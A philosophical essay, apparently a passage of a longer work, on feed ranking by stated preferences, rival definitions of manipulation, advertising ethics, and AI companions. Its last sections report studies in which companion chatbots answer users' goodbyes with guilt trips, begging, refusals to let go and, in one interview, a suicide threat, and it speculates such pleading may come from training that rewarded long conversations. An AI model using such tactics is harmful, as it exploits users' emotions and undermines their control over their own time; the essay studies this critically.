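Platforms already use stated preferences to some extent. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed that many of these platforms predict users' answers to survey questions about individual posts and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

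To test the effect of giving stated preferences more weight, Milli and colleagues simulated a feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted, out of roughly twenty the user had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. There may have been few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from, because the pool was small and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it.

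*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) is more encouraging on this point. When young adults arranged news feeds for themselves, they kept a similar amount of material from across the political divide. Their feeds were less like an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were, so they must have tended to move down posts that an engagement ranking would put near the top.

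Another approach is to ask people about their values. The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) lets users of X move sliders to see, for example, more posts that express humility and fewer about reputation. The paper cautions that people's personal values may differ from what they want in a feed. The same caution applies to Epstein and colleagues' results, because someone who cares deeply about tradition may go on X for jokes.

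How designers ask people what they want also seems to affect whether people prefer what they get. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview. Of these, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed, 29 per cent preferred the baseline and 23 per cent had no preference. Among participants who used structured manual settings, 33 per cent preferred the new feed and 28 per cent the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. These ratings are stated preferences, so they don't show whether people would still open the interview-based feed a month later, when they are tired and the engagement-based one is a tap away.

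## What manipulation is

Knowing whether a person endorses her choice is not enough to tell whether anyone manipulated her into it. That depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers still dispute. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) traces the word's psychological sense in English back only to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning only to the 1970s.

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) describes an imagined case in which Irving has given Tonya reasons to do something but failed to convince her. He could now charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, undermine her trust in her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to see what unites tactics as different as charm and nagging.

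People also use "manipulation" to mean rearranging a situation. In an example by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man, so he climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight, which it does. The man has fooled the police, but the clinic's admitting officer knows what he is doing and has no good alternative. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, says that the man manipulated the police psychologically and the officer situationally. Redrawing electoral districts to favour one party is also situational manipulation. Most definitions address psychological manipulation.

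### Four test cases

These cases help to compare the definitions:

- A couple selling their house bake biscuits before a viewing, because the smell makes visitors more inclined to make an offer.
- Janice has booked a holiday. Her father thinks she should save her money, but he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She sees exactly what he is doing, feels guilty anyway and cancels.
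- A teenager asks for a new phone every day until his mother, who thinks he doesn't need one, buys it.
- A smoker already knows the risks of smoking. Her doctor shows her a photograph of a diseased lung, and the fright makes her give up.

Most people would probably say that the sellers, the father and the teenager are being manipulative and that the doctor is not. The biscuits and the guilt trip come from Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, which pairs each with a similar case that is not manipulation. A baker who puts fresh biscuits by an open window also uses their smell to sell them. A father who tells his daughter to return money she has embezzled also makes her feel guilty. The difference seems to be that the smell is relevant to buying a biscuit but not a house, and that guilt is appropriate for embezzlement but not for a holiday.

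### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the person is not aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are open, since someone who argues with you wants you to follow the argument and a robber wants you to notice the gun. The biscuits fit this definition well, because visitors who enjoy the smell do not realise that it is affecting what they think of the house.

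Manipulation can be obvious, as with a guilt trip or a nagging teenager. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, repeats a more disturbing example by Moti Gorin, in which two colleagues compete for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding his motive. She relapses, her work suffers and she loses the promotion.

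Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer such cases by holding that open influence is either coercion or persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons (summarised in Werner, 2024, *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*). This is hard to believe in the case of the teenager and his mother. He did not offer her a bad argument, and he did not coerce her, since she could have kept saying no.

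Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether it occurs depends on the wrong person's behaviour. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride, and the buyer notices. Under this definition, the buyer's alertness means that no manipulation took place. Klenk thinks this could lead governments to train the public to be more alert instead of restraining salesmen. This objection seems weaker than the examples. Defenders of the definition can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, and we can blame people for what they try to do.

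Some philosophers say instead that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. This view fits Shakespeare's Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend while plotting to destroy him, but not the nagging teenager, whose intention is obvious.

### Influence that goes around reason

According to Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The biscuits fit this account well, since they affect how visitors decide without changing the house or its price.

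It is hard to say what counts as perverting a decision. If an influence must bypass reasoning completely to count, as people often imagine subliminal advertising does, then hardly anything is manipulation. Tonya can still think about whether to give in to any of Irving's tactics, so none of them would count. But counting every influence other than rational argument would include far too much. The doctor would be manipulating the smoker, because the photograph tells her nothing new. Cohen points out that people also smile at a clerk to get better service and dress smartly for job interviews, without offering an argument.

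Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, suggests two reasons why we do not call a man manipulative for wearing cologne on a date: anyone who agrees to a date knows to expect such things, and he is not exploiting any special knowledge of the other person. The second reason cannot be the whole explanation, because the couple who bake biscuits know nothing special about their visitors either.

One could count fitting emotions as part of reason, so that a smoker's fear of lung disease would be a rational response to a real danger. This is sensible, but we would still have to say which emotions are fitting, and the idea that manipulation bypasses reason does not help with that.

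Gorin and Massimo Renzo accept that manipulation is bad for a person's reasoning, but deny that it has to bypass her reasoning. Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Renzo (2025) says the manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The photograph is then not manipulative, because it helps the smoker act on a reason he already had.

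Renzo's mention of wrong reasons matters when manipulation benefits the person being manipulated. In another of Barnhill's examples, a patient refuses to take his heart medicine until a nurse asks flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. He then takes it, which is what he has most reason to do, but he does it to please her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many kinds of reasons, and that the account is hard to assess until we know which kinds it covers. For example, by the end of the week the teenager's nagging has given his mother a new reason to buy the phone, which is that he will stop asking. If that kind of reason counts, she may have responded to it perfectly well.

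### Tricks

In an influential 1996 definition, Noggle pictures beliefs, desires and emotions as levers in a person's mind, and a manipulator as someone who tries to move them away from their ideal settings. He thinks beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision, desires should fit what we believe we have reason to do, and emotions should draw our attention to whatever matters most.

Deception is then only one kind of manipulation. Iago gives Othello false beliefs and also makes him far too suspicious. The couple's biscuits make visitors give weight to something irrelevant. The doctor's photograph is not manipulation, because it moves the smoker's fear closer to what the danger deserves.

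Noggle had to decide whose ideals should count, since people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He chose the ideals of the person doing the influencing. If the target's ideals counted, he argued, an influencer who didn't know them could not tell whether he was manipulating her. His choice also makes manipulation resemble lying, which depends on what the speaker believes, so that someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood is not lying.

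This choice has awkward results. In a later version of the guilt trip, Janice's father really thinks New York is too dangerous and that she ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents. By Noggle's test he is not manipulating her, although he says the same kind of thing with the same effect. Werner imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her, and who sincerely thinks she should be afraid. Another of Werner's characters, Egon, believes that other people are in their ideal state whenever they are serving his interests. Egon can never manipulate anyone by this test, however much he deceives people and plays on their feelings, because he never moves them away from what he considers their ideal.

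These cases are a serious problem for a definition that depends only on the influencer's own standards. Other philosophers use objective standards, which would count Egon and the principal as manipulators, but they then have to say how much guilt a holiday really deserves.

Barnhill keeps the manipulator's ideals but argues that Noggle's definition is too broad in another way. In one of her examples, a vice-president flatters an insecure president's image of himself as tough so that he will approve harsh policies. In another, an adviser tells the president that the same policies will get him re-elected. The adviser may be making the president more selfish than he should be, but seems to be appealing to the president's interests rather than manipulating him. Barnhill therefore adds that the person must fall short of the ideals in a way that is typically against her own interests, or probably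 so in the present situation. Her definition still covers the nurse, because giving in to flirtation is typically unwise even when it happens to help.

Defining manipulation as trickery works less well for peer pressure. Suppose a boy's friends tell him openly that they will drop him if he doesn't smoke. He is right to believe them, and it is natural to be upset about losing them. They haven't tricked him, but most people would say they are manipulating him.

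### Pressure

In a 1986 book on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced he should take a drug. His doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses, so he takes it, still unconvinced, to stay on good terms with her. He could refuse without great difficulty, though it would be awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King class such cases, which lie between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

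This account fits peer pressure, guilt trips and nagging, all of which make it unpleasant to say no. Such pressure differs from coercion in degree. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say it becomes coercion when the incentive is so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist it.

But the smell of biscuits doesn't put anyone under pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Faden and Beauchamp also recognise a psychological form, in which one person changes another's mental processes other than understanding. Barnhill replies that this would make it manipulative to ask someone out flirtatiously.

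### Attempts to unify trickery and pressure

The simplest solution is to accept both. In 1978, Rudinow defined manipulation as deceiving people or playing on a supposed weakness of theirs. He counted pressure as manipulation only when the manipulator expects it to work because of such a weakness.

An either-or definition can cover a wide range of cases, but it does not explain why we use one word for all of them. It may also include too much. In a case that Todd adapts from Rudinow, a man earns a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk. He tells drivers heading for Pinsk that an accident has closed the road and that they should go to Minsk instead. Todd thinks the drivers would later feel duped but probably not manipulated, because the man used no particular insight into them and relied only on people's general tendency to believe what they are told.

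In his newer account, from 2025, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which he thinks trickery and pressure have in common. Trickery leads someone into a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while pressure leads her to act against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. The teenager's mother makes the second kind of mistake if she buys the phone while still thinking she shouldn't.

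She might instead calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. If that decision is sensible, she has made no mistake. Noggle could say that the teenager has then forced a bargain on her instead of manipulating her. But he behaves the same way whether or not she makes a mistake, and many people would call his behaviour manipulative without asking what she was thinking.

Klenk focuses on the manipulator's attitude instead. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a particular method, and disregards whether that method will reveal to her any reasons she may have for it. Klenk calls this careless influence. The couple choose biscuits because they work, and would have chosen them even if the smell revealed nothing about the house.

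Klenk's definition covers both open and hidden tactics, and it doesn't require showing that anyone made a mistake. A manipulator may care very much that the other person has good reasons. A parent who tricks a child into eating vegetables, knowing they are healthy, is still manipulating the child, because the trick isn't meant to show the child why to eat them.

The drawback is that the definition is much wider than ordinary usage. Under it, a job applicant acts manipulatively if he would wear a suit whether or not it revealed anything about his abilities. If two doctors show a smoker the same photograph, and only one of them would have used any picture that worked, only that doctor is manipulating her. Klenk accepts such results because he does not think manipulation is bad by definition and expects that it is often permissible. He also defines only manipulative action, not what it takes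 for someone to have been manipulated.

Other philosophers also think manipulation doesn't require a deliberate plan to lead someone astray. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, seemingly to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend that. Even these accounts require some attitude, and Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify one.

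### A concept without a sharp boundary

It may be a mistake to look for one feature that all manipulation shares. In 1995 Felicia Ackerman listed features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and an ulterior motive, and argued that none is necessary or sufficient by itself. Barnhill found this view tempting, and joked that she would fall back on it when readers produced counterexamples to her own definition.

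Cohen has developed the idea furthest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well this image fits depends on several features:

- whether the influencer intends to work on the person in this way
- whether he gets inside her head
- whether he exploits her psychological vulnerabilities
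- whether what he does is hard for her to see
- whether it has effects she does not want
- how far it departs from what people would expect in the situation

An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and many of them come in degrees, so cases range from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation with no sharp line between them. Wearing a smart suit to an interview has few of these features, since interviewers expect applicants to dress well.

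The table shows how each account would probably classify the four test cases. Some verdicts depend on details that the cases leave open.

| Account | Biscuits | Guilt trip | Nagging | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interfering with responses to reasons | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
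| Trickery | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pressure alone | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception or playing on a weakness | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he counts on her weakness | No |
| Inducing a mistake | Yes | Yes | Only if she acts against her judgement | No |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the doctor's attitude |
| Resemblance to clear cases | Strong | Fairly strong | Moderate | Slight |

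Rudinow's either-or definition comes closest to the usual judgements, but only because the word "weakness" is so flexible. The doctor plays on the smoker's fear, so to clear him of manipulation we have to say that fear of lung disease is not a weakness, presumably because the fear is appropriate. Rudinow's definition therefore needs a standard for appropriate emotions, just as Noggle's does.

Nagging divides the accounts most. It is open, involves no deception, and can give the other person a real reason to comply. This is some evidence for Cohen's view, because people who agree on every fact about the teenager could still disagree about whether to call him manipulative. It is harder to make rules using a concept with unclear boundaries, although the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right. Barnhill has since suggested that in practical ethics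 it is often more useful to identify the feature that made people complain of manipulation and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

### What makes manipulation wrong

Manipulation often does harm. A manipulative partner can wear someone down until she depends on him, and a manipulative salesman can take a customer's savings. Harm makes manipulation worse, but it cannot be the only thing wrong with manipulation, because people also object to being manipulated for their own good. A nurse may save a patient's life by manipulating him, and he could still resent how she did it.

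Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, observes that manipulation, like lying and paternalistic coercion, displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly affected. This supports a broader argument from welfare. If people usually know better than others what is good for them, a general practice of manipulating them will tend to leave them worse off, even if it sometimes helps.

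Many writers think manipulation is wrong because it reduces a person's autonomy, her ability to govern her own life. This would explain why medical ethicists usually think consent obtained by manipulation is not valid. But suppose Tonya has decided, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner, and is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away. He has helped her carry out her own decision, yet it would have been better if he had done so without manipulating her. Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that he reduced her autonomy for an evening to protect it for years.

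Sarah Buss raised a deeper objection in 2005, arguing that manipulation doesn't take away a person's ability to choose, and usually relies on it. The father's guilt trip works only because Janice herself decides to cancel. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would want to avoid all manipulation. Falling in love often involves a lot of it, and few people would want a courtship without any.

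Both points have replies. Someone with false beliefs can still choose, but she is less able to achieve her aims, which is a loss of autonomy in one sense. And if people would welcome some manipulation in courtship, that may only show that such manipulation is not wrongful. Still, Buss seems right that we cannot assume manipulation always reduces autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* similarly argues that a person can be fully autonomous while being manipulated. On that view, researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces its users' autonomy.

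Critics can also misuse the idea of lost autonomy. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire accused them of inferring manipulation from purchases they considered foolish, and of showing contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not this is fair to them, a choice that looks foolish to an observer is not evidence of manipulation.

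Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as things to operate. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. The idea goes back to Kant, who held that we must not use people merely as means. If this idea allowed us to offer one another only unemotional arguments, it would rule out the doctor's photograph. In Renzo's version, which avoids this problem, manipulators serve their own ends by using a person's own ability to respond to reasons.

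This account explains several of the difficult cases. It includes Buss's claim that the person still chooses, and it places the wrong in how the manipulator uses that choice. Renzo also applies it to manipulation for someone's own good. The nurse wants her patient to live, which he presumably wants too, but she does not treat him as free to decide whether and how to pursue that goal. It is less clear that the account explains why trivial cases, such as a child sulking until somebody plays with him, are wrong.

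Gibert (2023) argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right. Most of these explanations rest on the opposite assumption, shared by most philosophers, that we can describe what makes manipulation wrong without mentioning any other wrong. If a man manipulates a pensioner into handing over her savings, for example, we could say that he wrongs her by taking property she has not validly agreed to give him, without appealing to a special wrong of manipulation.

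The guilt trip is a harder case for Gibert. Janice's father took nothing from her, and she was free to go on holiday. If he wronged her, it is not obvious which right he infringed. Gibert cannot answer that it was her right not to be manipulated, because that would reintroduce the special wrong she wants to do without. She has to find a right that we have independent grounds to believe in, or say that the father did nothing wrong.

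### Whether it is always wrong

People who agree on why manipulation is wrong can still disagree about how strong the objection to it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an interrogator who could manipulate a terrorist into revealing where in a city she has hidden a bomb.

If manipulation is absolutely wrong, he must not do it, whatever happens to the city. Few philosophers accept this.

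If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning always wrong unless something outweighs it, he may manipulate her because so many lives are at stake. But the objection to manipulating her remains, so if he could get the same answer just as quickly by honest means, he ought to do that instead.

If manipulation is only presumptively (*prima facie*) wrong, we assume by default that it is wrong, but particular circumstances can cancel the objection completely. The interrogator might then have no moral reason to prefer an honest method.

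Baron combines these views. A footballer who tricks a defender by pretending to go left has done nothing wrong and needs no justification, because misdirection is part of the game. The interrogator needs a justification and has one. This seems more plausible than treating both cases alike.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is even *pro tanto* wrong. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also thinks it does a great deal of good as a "social lubricant", by helping people cooperate and get past psychological barriers when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse.

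Part of this disagreement is about words. Cohen says that calming an insecure guest by non-rational means so that she can enjoy a party is manipulation, but most people would call it kindness. The more kinds of harmless behaviour a definition includes, the less reason there is to presume that manipulation is wrong. Cohen's argument is harder to dismiss for cases that people ordinarily call manipulation, such as telling a small child that getting dressed quickly will prove she is a grown-up. If a parent needs no excuse for that, some manipulation is not even slightly wrong.

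## When shaping a taste is manipulation and when it is information

Definitions of manipulation that rely on error work best for beliefs. If the music service falsely tells the jazz listener that her favourite saxophonist has retired, she has a false belief, and any preference based on it is faulty too. But if the service simply gets her to like pop, her liking can't be false, because liking a song doesn't involve claiming anything about it. Noggle thought that desires should fit what a person believes she has reason to do, but most people need no reason to prefer one tune to another. Anyone who says that the service tricked her into liking pop therefore has to explain what is wrong with that taste.

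### What could make a liking faulty

A conflict between a taste and a person's other values doesn't show which of them is at fault. Someone brought up to think dancing is sinful may find that she loves it, and her upbringing may be the problem. An influence can also change a person's values along with her tastes. In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth describes Richard Lippke's argument that advertising promotes a whole consumer way of life. People who have accepted that way of life will naturally approve of the desires that come with it.

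A desire can also seem too strong for its object, as when a man skips meals to pay for designer trainers. If he wants them because he thinks they will make him run faster, and they don't, his desire is excessive by his own standards. If he just loves them, his critic has to say how much love a pair of trainers deserves, and answer the same question for other things people love, such as rare stamps.

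False associations are a more promising place to look for a mistake in a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the Marlboro man, whose vitality helped to sell cigarettes, which cause lung cancer. Few smokers would have said that cigarettes made them vigorous, so it is hard to identify a false belief. Noggle suggested in 1995 that people also have "quasi-beliefs", which influence desires as beliefs do, but which people do not form from evidence, cannot find by introspection and would not assert. If a quasi-belief contradicts something the person believes, a desire that depends on it contains a hidden mistake.

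But the association may be part of what a person enjoys. The business professor Theodore Levitt argued that people buy cosmetics for hope and adventure as well as for colour and scent. A woman isn't mistaken if she enjoys the thought of adventure while knowing that the lipstick won't bring it. One could point out the association to her and see whether she likes the lipstick less.

This suggests asking whether a person would keep a taste if she knew how it arose. John Christman's version, which Aylsworth adopts, asks whether she would have resisted the process that produced her desire if she had thought about it reasonably clearly. The process matters because a person can keep a taste while objecting to how she got it. She may also stop liking a band because she remembers that a former boyfriend introduced her to it, even though he did nothing wrong.

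Perhaps a taste can be manipulated without being faulty. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines that Desdemona really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it. Similarly, there may be nothing wrong with liking pop, even if the service manipulated the listener into liking it. This seems the best approach to tastes, since nobody has to rank jazz above pop, but it requires a standard for judging the influence. Klenk thinks a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, so he has to say what people are entitled to from those who influence them.

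### The advertising debate

Philosophers applied several of these ideas to advertising in the 1980s. In *Advertising and behavior control*, Arrington (1982) argues that exaggeration, constant repetition and even subliminal messages do not usually violate people's autonomy. He imagines seeing a commercial for a beard product and suddenly wanting to look young again. Following Hayek, he argues that this desire can be his own even though a commercial produced it, just as his liking for Satie's music was his own when it first struck him.

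Arrington judges a desire by whether the person who has it accepts it on reflection. A kleptomaniac often rejects his desire to steal, and Arrington rejects his own desire for a steak sauce whose irritating advertisements fixed its name in his mind. But he accepts most of the desires that advertising gives him. His best evidence is that he often buys the same product again "without regret or remorse".

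Repeat purchases are weak evidence, because the circularity argument applies to them too and people also buy things again from habit. Arrington also rejects David Braybrooke's argument that consumers might want different things if they had better information and more options. He replies that people would always want different things in a different world, and that nobody would want shelter in a tropical paradise. But better information changes only what the consumer knows about the world. If she would stop wanting a product after learning one relevant fact, her desire for it depends on her ignorance. Arrington is right, though, that a rational choice can't require knowing every fact.

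Crisp replied to Arrington in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), arguing that most people have a second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge. If an advertiser manipulates them in this way into wanting a drink, that want conflicts with their second-order desire, even if they are happy to have it. If the advertisement works by linking the drink to an unconscious wish for youth, they also cannot weigh that wish against other reasons.

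Arrington said that an advertiser controls buyers only if he ensures every condition necessary for the purchase, including, for a drink, their thirst. Crisp answered that, on this definition, an evil genius who used mind control to make you dance a jig would not be controlling you if he relied on a desire you already had. This objection is good, but Crisp's appeal to people's desire not to be manipulated is less helpful, because we still have to know which advertisements manipulate them.

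People may also welcome some hidden influence. Aylsworth mentions Andrew Sneddon's example of a benevolent neuroscientist who helps someone stick to her plan to drink more tea. Aylsworth concludes that advertisers who manipulate desires act wrongly only if their audience would reject the methods they use or the ends they serve.

Tom Beauchamp also argued that advertising can be manipulative when it does not work by informing people. Michael Phillips agreed in 1997 that some advertising is manipulative, but he gathered a large body of evidence that its critics vastly overestimate its power. If he is right, advertising does not override people's autonomy on anything like the scale Crisp feared. But an advertisement can be manipulative even if it has little effect, so his evidence does not show that any particular advertisement is free of manipulation. His evidence also predates services that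 can test thousands of messages to find which ones work on each user.

### From a true description to a moment of weakness

Suppose the music service wants the jazz listener to play more pop. It could accurately tell her that a pop song uses the kind of harmony she loves in jazz. If she then likes the song for its harmony, the service has informed her, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

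The service could also give her a free week of pop. This may change her taste and not just a belief, but hearing the music is the best way for her to find out whether she likes it, and she can easily guess why the service is offering the free week. Free samples are more suspect if the product is addictive or if the sample is much better than what the customer will get later.

The service could instead tell her only the truths that suit it. Suppose 100 jazz lovers try its pop channel and 10 of them stop liking jazz. The service shows her reviews by those 10 and none by the other 90. Every review is true, but she will probably conclude that most jazz lovers who try pop stop liking jazz. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

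The service can't avoid this problem by showing her everything, because she doesn't have time to read it all. Someone has to choose, and the choice can influence her even if it leaves her with no false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that nutrition labels may lead people to choose food for their health rather than for its taste. But the need to choose doesn't excuse every choice, just as the unavoidable bumping on a crowded train doesn't entitle a passenger to push a rival for a job out of the door.

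Whether a service is informing or manipulating a listener therefore depends on why it chose its statements, as well as on whether they are true. It may have chosen them because they bear on her decision, or only because they get her to do what it wants.

Teachers and critics also choose which truths to present, and they openly try to change people's tastes. A music teacher chooses ten pieces out of thousands and hopes her pupils will love them. A critic tells readers to listen for the bass line. The pupils know what their teacher is trying to do, and the readers can listen for the bass line and decide it is dull. Good teaching also makes people better at judging the next piece. Sneddon thinks people need a rich vocabulary and an openness to other ways of living to evaluate their own lives, and objects that advertising reduces both. Some teaching reduces them too. A teacher who makes pupils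 ashamed of liking pop may get them to prefer Bach without showing them anything to like in his music.

Software can be more like the good teacher. Carroll and colleagues note that a system that orders maths exercises would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. A person could also ask a recommender to get her more interested in mathematics, in which case she would have consented to the influence.

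If the music service shows pop songs alongside pictures of beautiful people at parties, it tells the listener nothing about the songs. She may simply enjoy the glamour. But if she came to like the songs because she vaguely felt that listening to them would help her make friends, and she would reject that idea as soon as she noticed it, her liking depends on a false association.

Autoplay starts the next song unless a listener stops it, without making any claims and sometimes without showing any images. She can see this happening. Jongepier and Klenk use Netflix's autoplay, which is also visible, to ask whether online manipulation has to be hidden. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) discusses designs that capture people's attention and keep them using a service against their will. Autoplay is a convenience when it plays the rest of an album she has chosen.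 It looks more like manipulation if the service turns it on by default, hides the setting and relies on her being too tired to look for it.

Now suppose the software learns that she finds it hardest to stop after eleven at night, and plays its most tempting songs then. The service uses that time because it is when she is least able to act on her own judgement. This fits definitions of manipulation that mention exploiting a weakness, and also Klenk's idea of careless influence. The main doubt is whether manipulation requires a person to intend it.

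### A chatbot that pleads with people to stay

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, and they collected 200 replies from each app.

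On five of the six apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies to a user's goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The figure ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six randomly assigned replies, and people could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

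| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Describes grabbing their arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demands an answer before they leave | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
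| Says it needs them and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold boost in engagement, but engagement started from a very low level, and even the most effective reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer on average. The promise of one more thing made people curious, while the other replies made some angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Among the people whose further messages the researchers coded, 75.4 per cent said again that they wanted to leave. Many were also polite to the chatbot, as they might have been to a person.

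In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges. They rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined to stop using the app or criticise it to others. The begging and the refusal to let go made them more inclined to do both. Companies therefore can't rely on complaints to find out that people see the most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, as manipulative.

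The experiments used a chatbot that people had just started using. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom shared parts of their chats. Some companions begged for love or said they needed the user's care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the interviews suggest guilt could matter more in a long relationship than in a 15-minute chat.

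Pleading pressures people by making it unpleasant to leave, and if the chatbot cannot suffer, it also tricks them into feeling guilty about a harm that does not exist. Neither study shows that pleading gives people a lasting taste for a chatbot's company. If it did, that taste would clearly be a product of manipulation, unless manipulation requires an intention that nobody had.

### Can a system with no intentions manipulate?

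The farewell study does not establish where the replies came from. A company might have asked for them, or a language model might have learned pleading from novels or from training that rewarded it for keeping people talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out five ways to think about such cases.

One view is that manipulation needs no intention. Klenk argues that if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, what is wrong with Othello's state of mind would be the same. Similarly, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, count an interface design as a "dark pattern" if it benefits the designer at the user's expense by altering her options or the information she sees, whatever the designer intended. They found many dark patterns in each of the five companion apps they examined. But if intention is dropped altogether, pure accidents could count as manipulation. Carroll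 and colleagues point out that an untrained system producing random outputs could, by an extraordinary coincidence, say exactly what a manipulator would.

Others hold that manipulation requires intention. This explains why it sounds odd to apologise for manipulating someone and add that you didn't mean to. On this view, a chatbot without intentions could be a manipulator's tool, but if no person intended its pleas, nobody manipulated the user. That seems hard to accept if the pleas led her to spend ten minutes comforting the chatbot.

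As a compromise, Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that we might speak as if machines manipulated people, even if machines don't literally do so, as Jongepier and Klenk explain in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. Sven Nyholm similarly speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. Speaking this way avoids attributing human intentions to software, but we would still have to decide whether the usual objections to manipulation apply. Pepp and colleagues propose asking what purpose we want the concept of manipulation to serve.

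Klenk gives a fourth answer in his account of manipulative action. A system can manipulate people if it influences them without regard for whether its methods reveal reasons to them. This clearly covers a chatbot trained only to prolong conversations. It would also cover a recommender trained only on listening time, even if it happened to recommend wonderful music for good reasons.

The last answer is that a system is manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) compares this to negligence, which depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. A company that now rewards chatbots for long conversations can hardly say that manipulative farewells are unforeseeable, and the results for Flourish suggest that they are avoidable. But on this view, two chatbots could send identical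 pleas and only the one with less careful designers would be manipulative, even though the user would have the same complaint in both cases.

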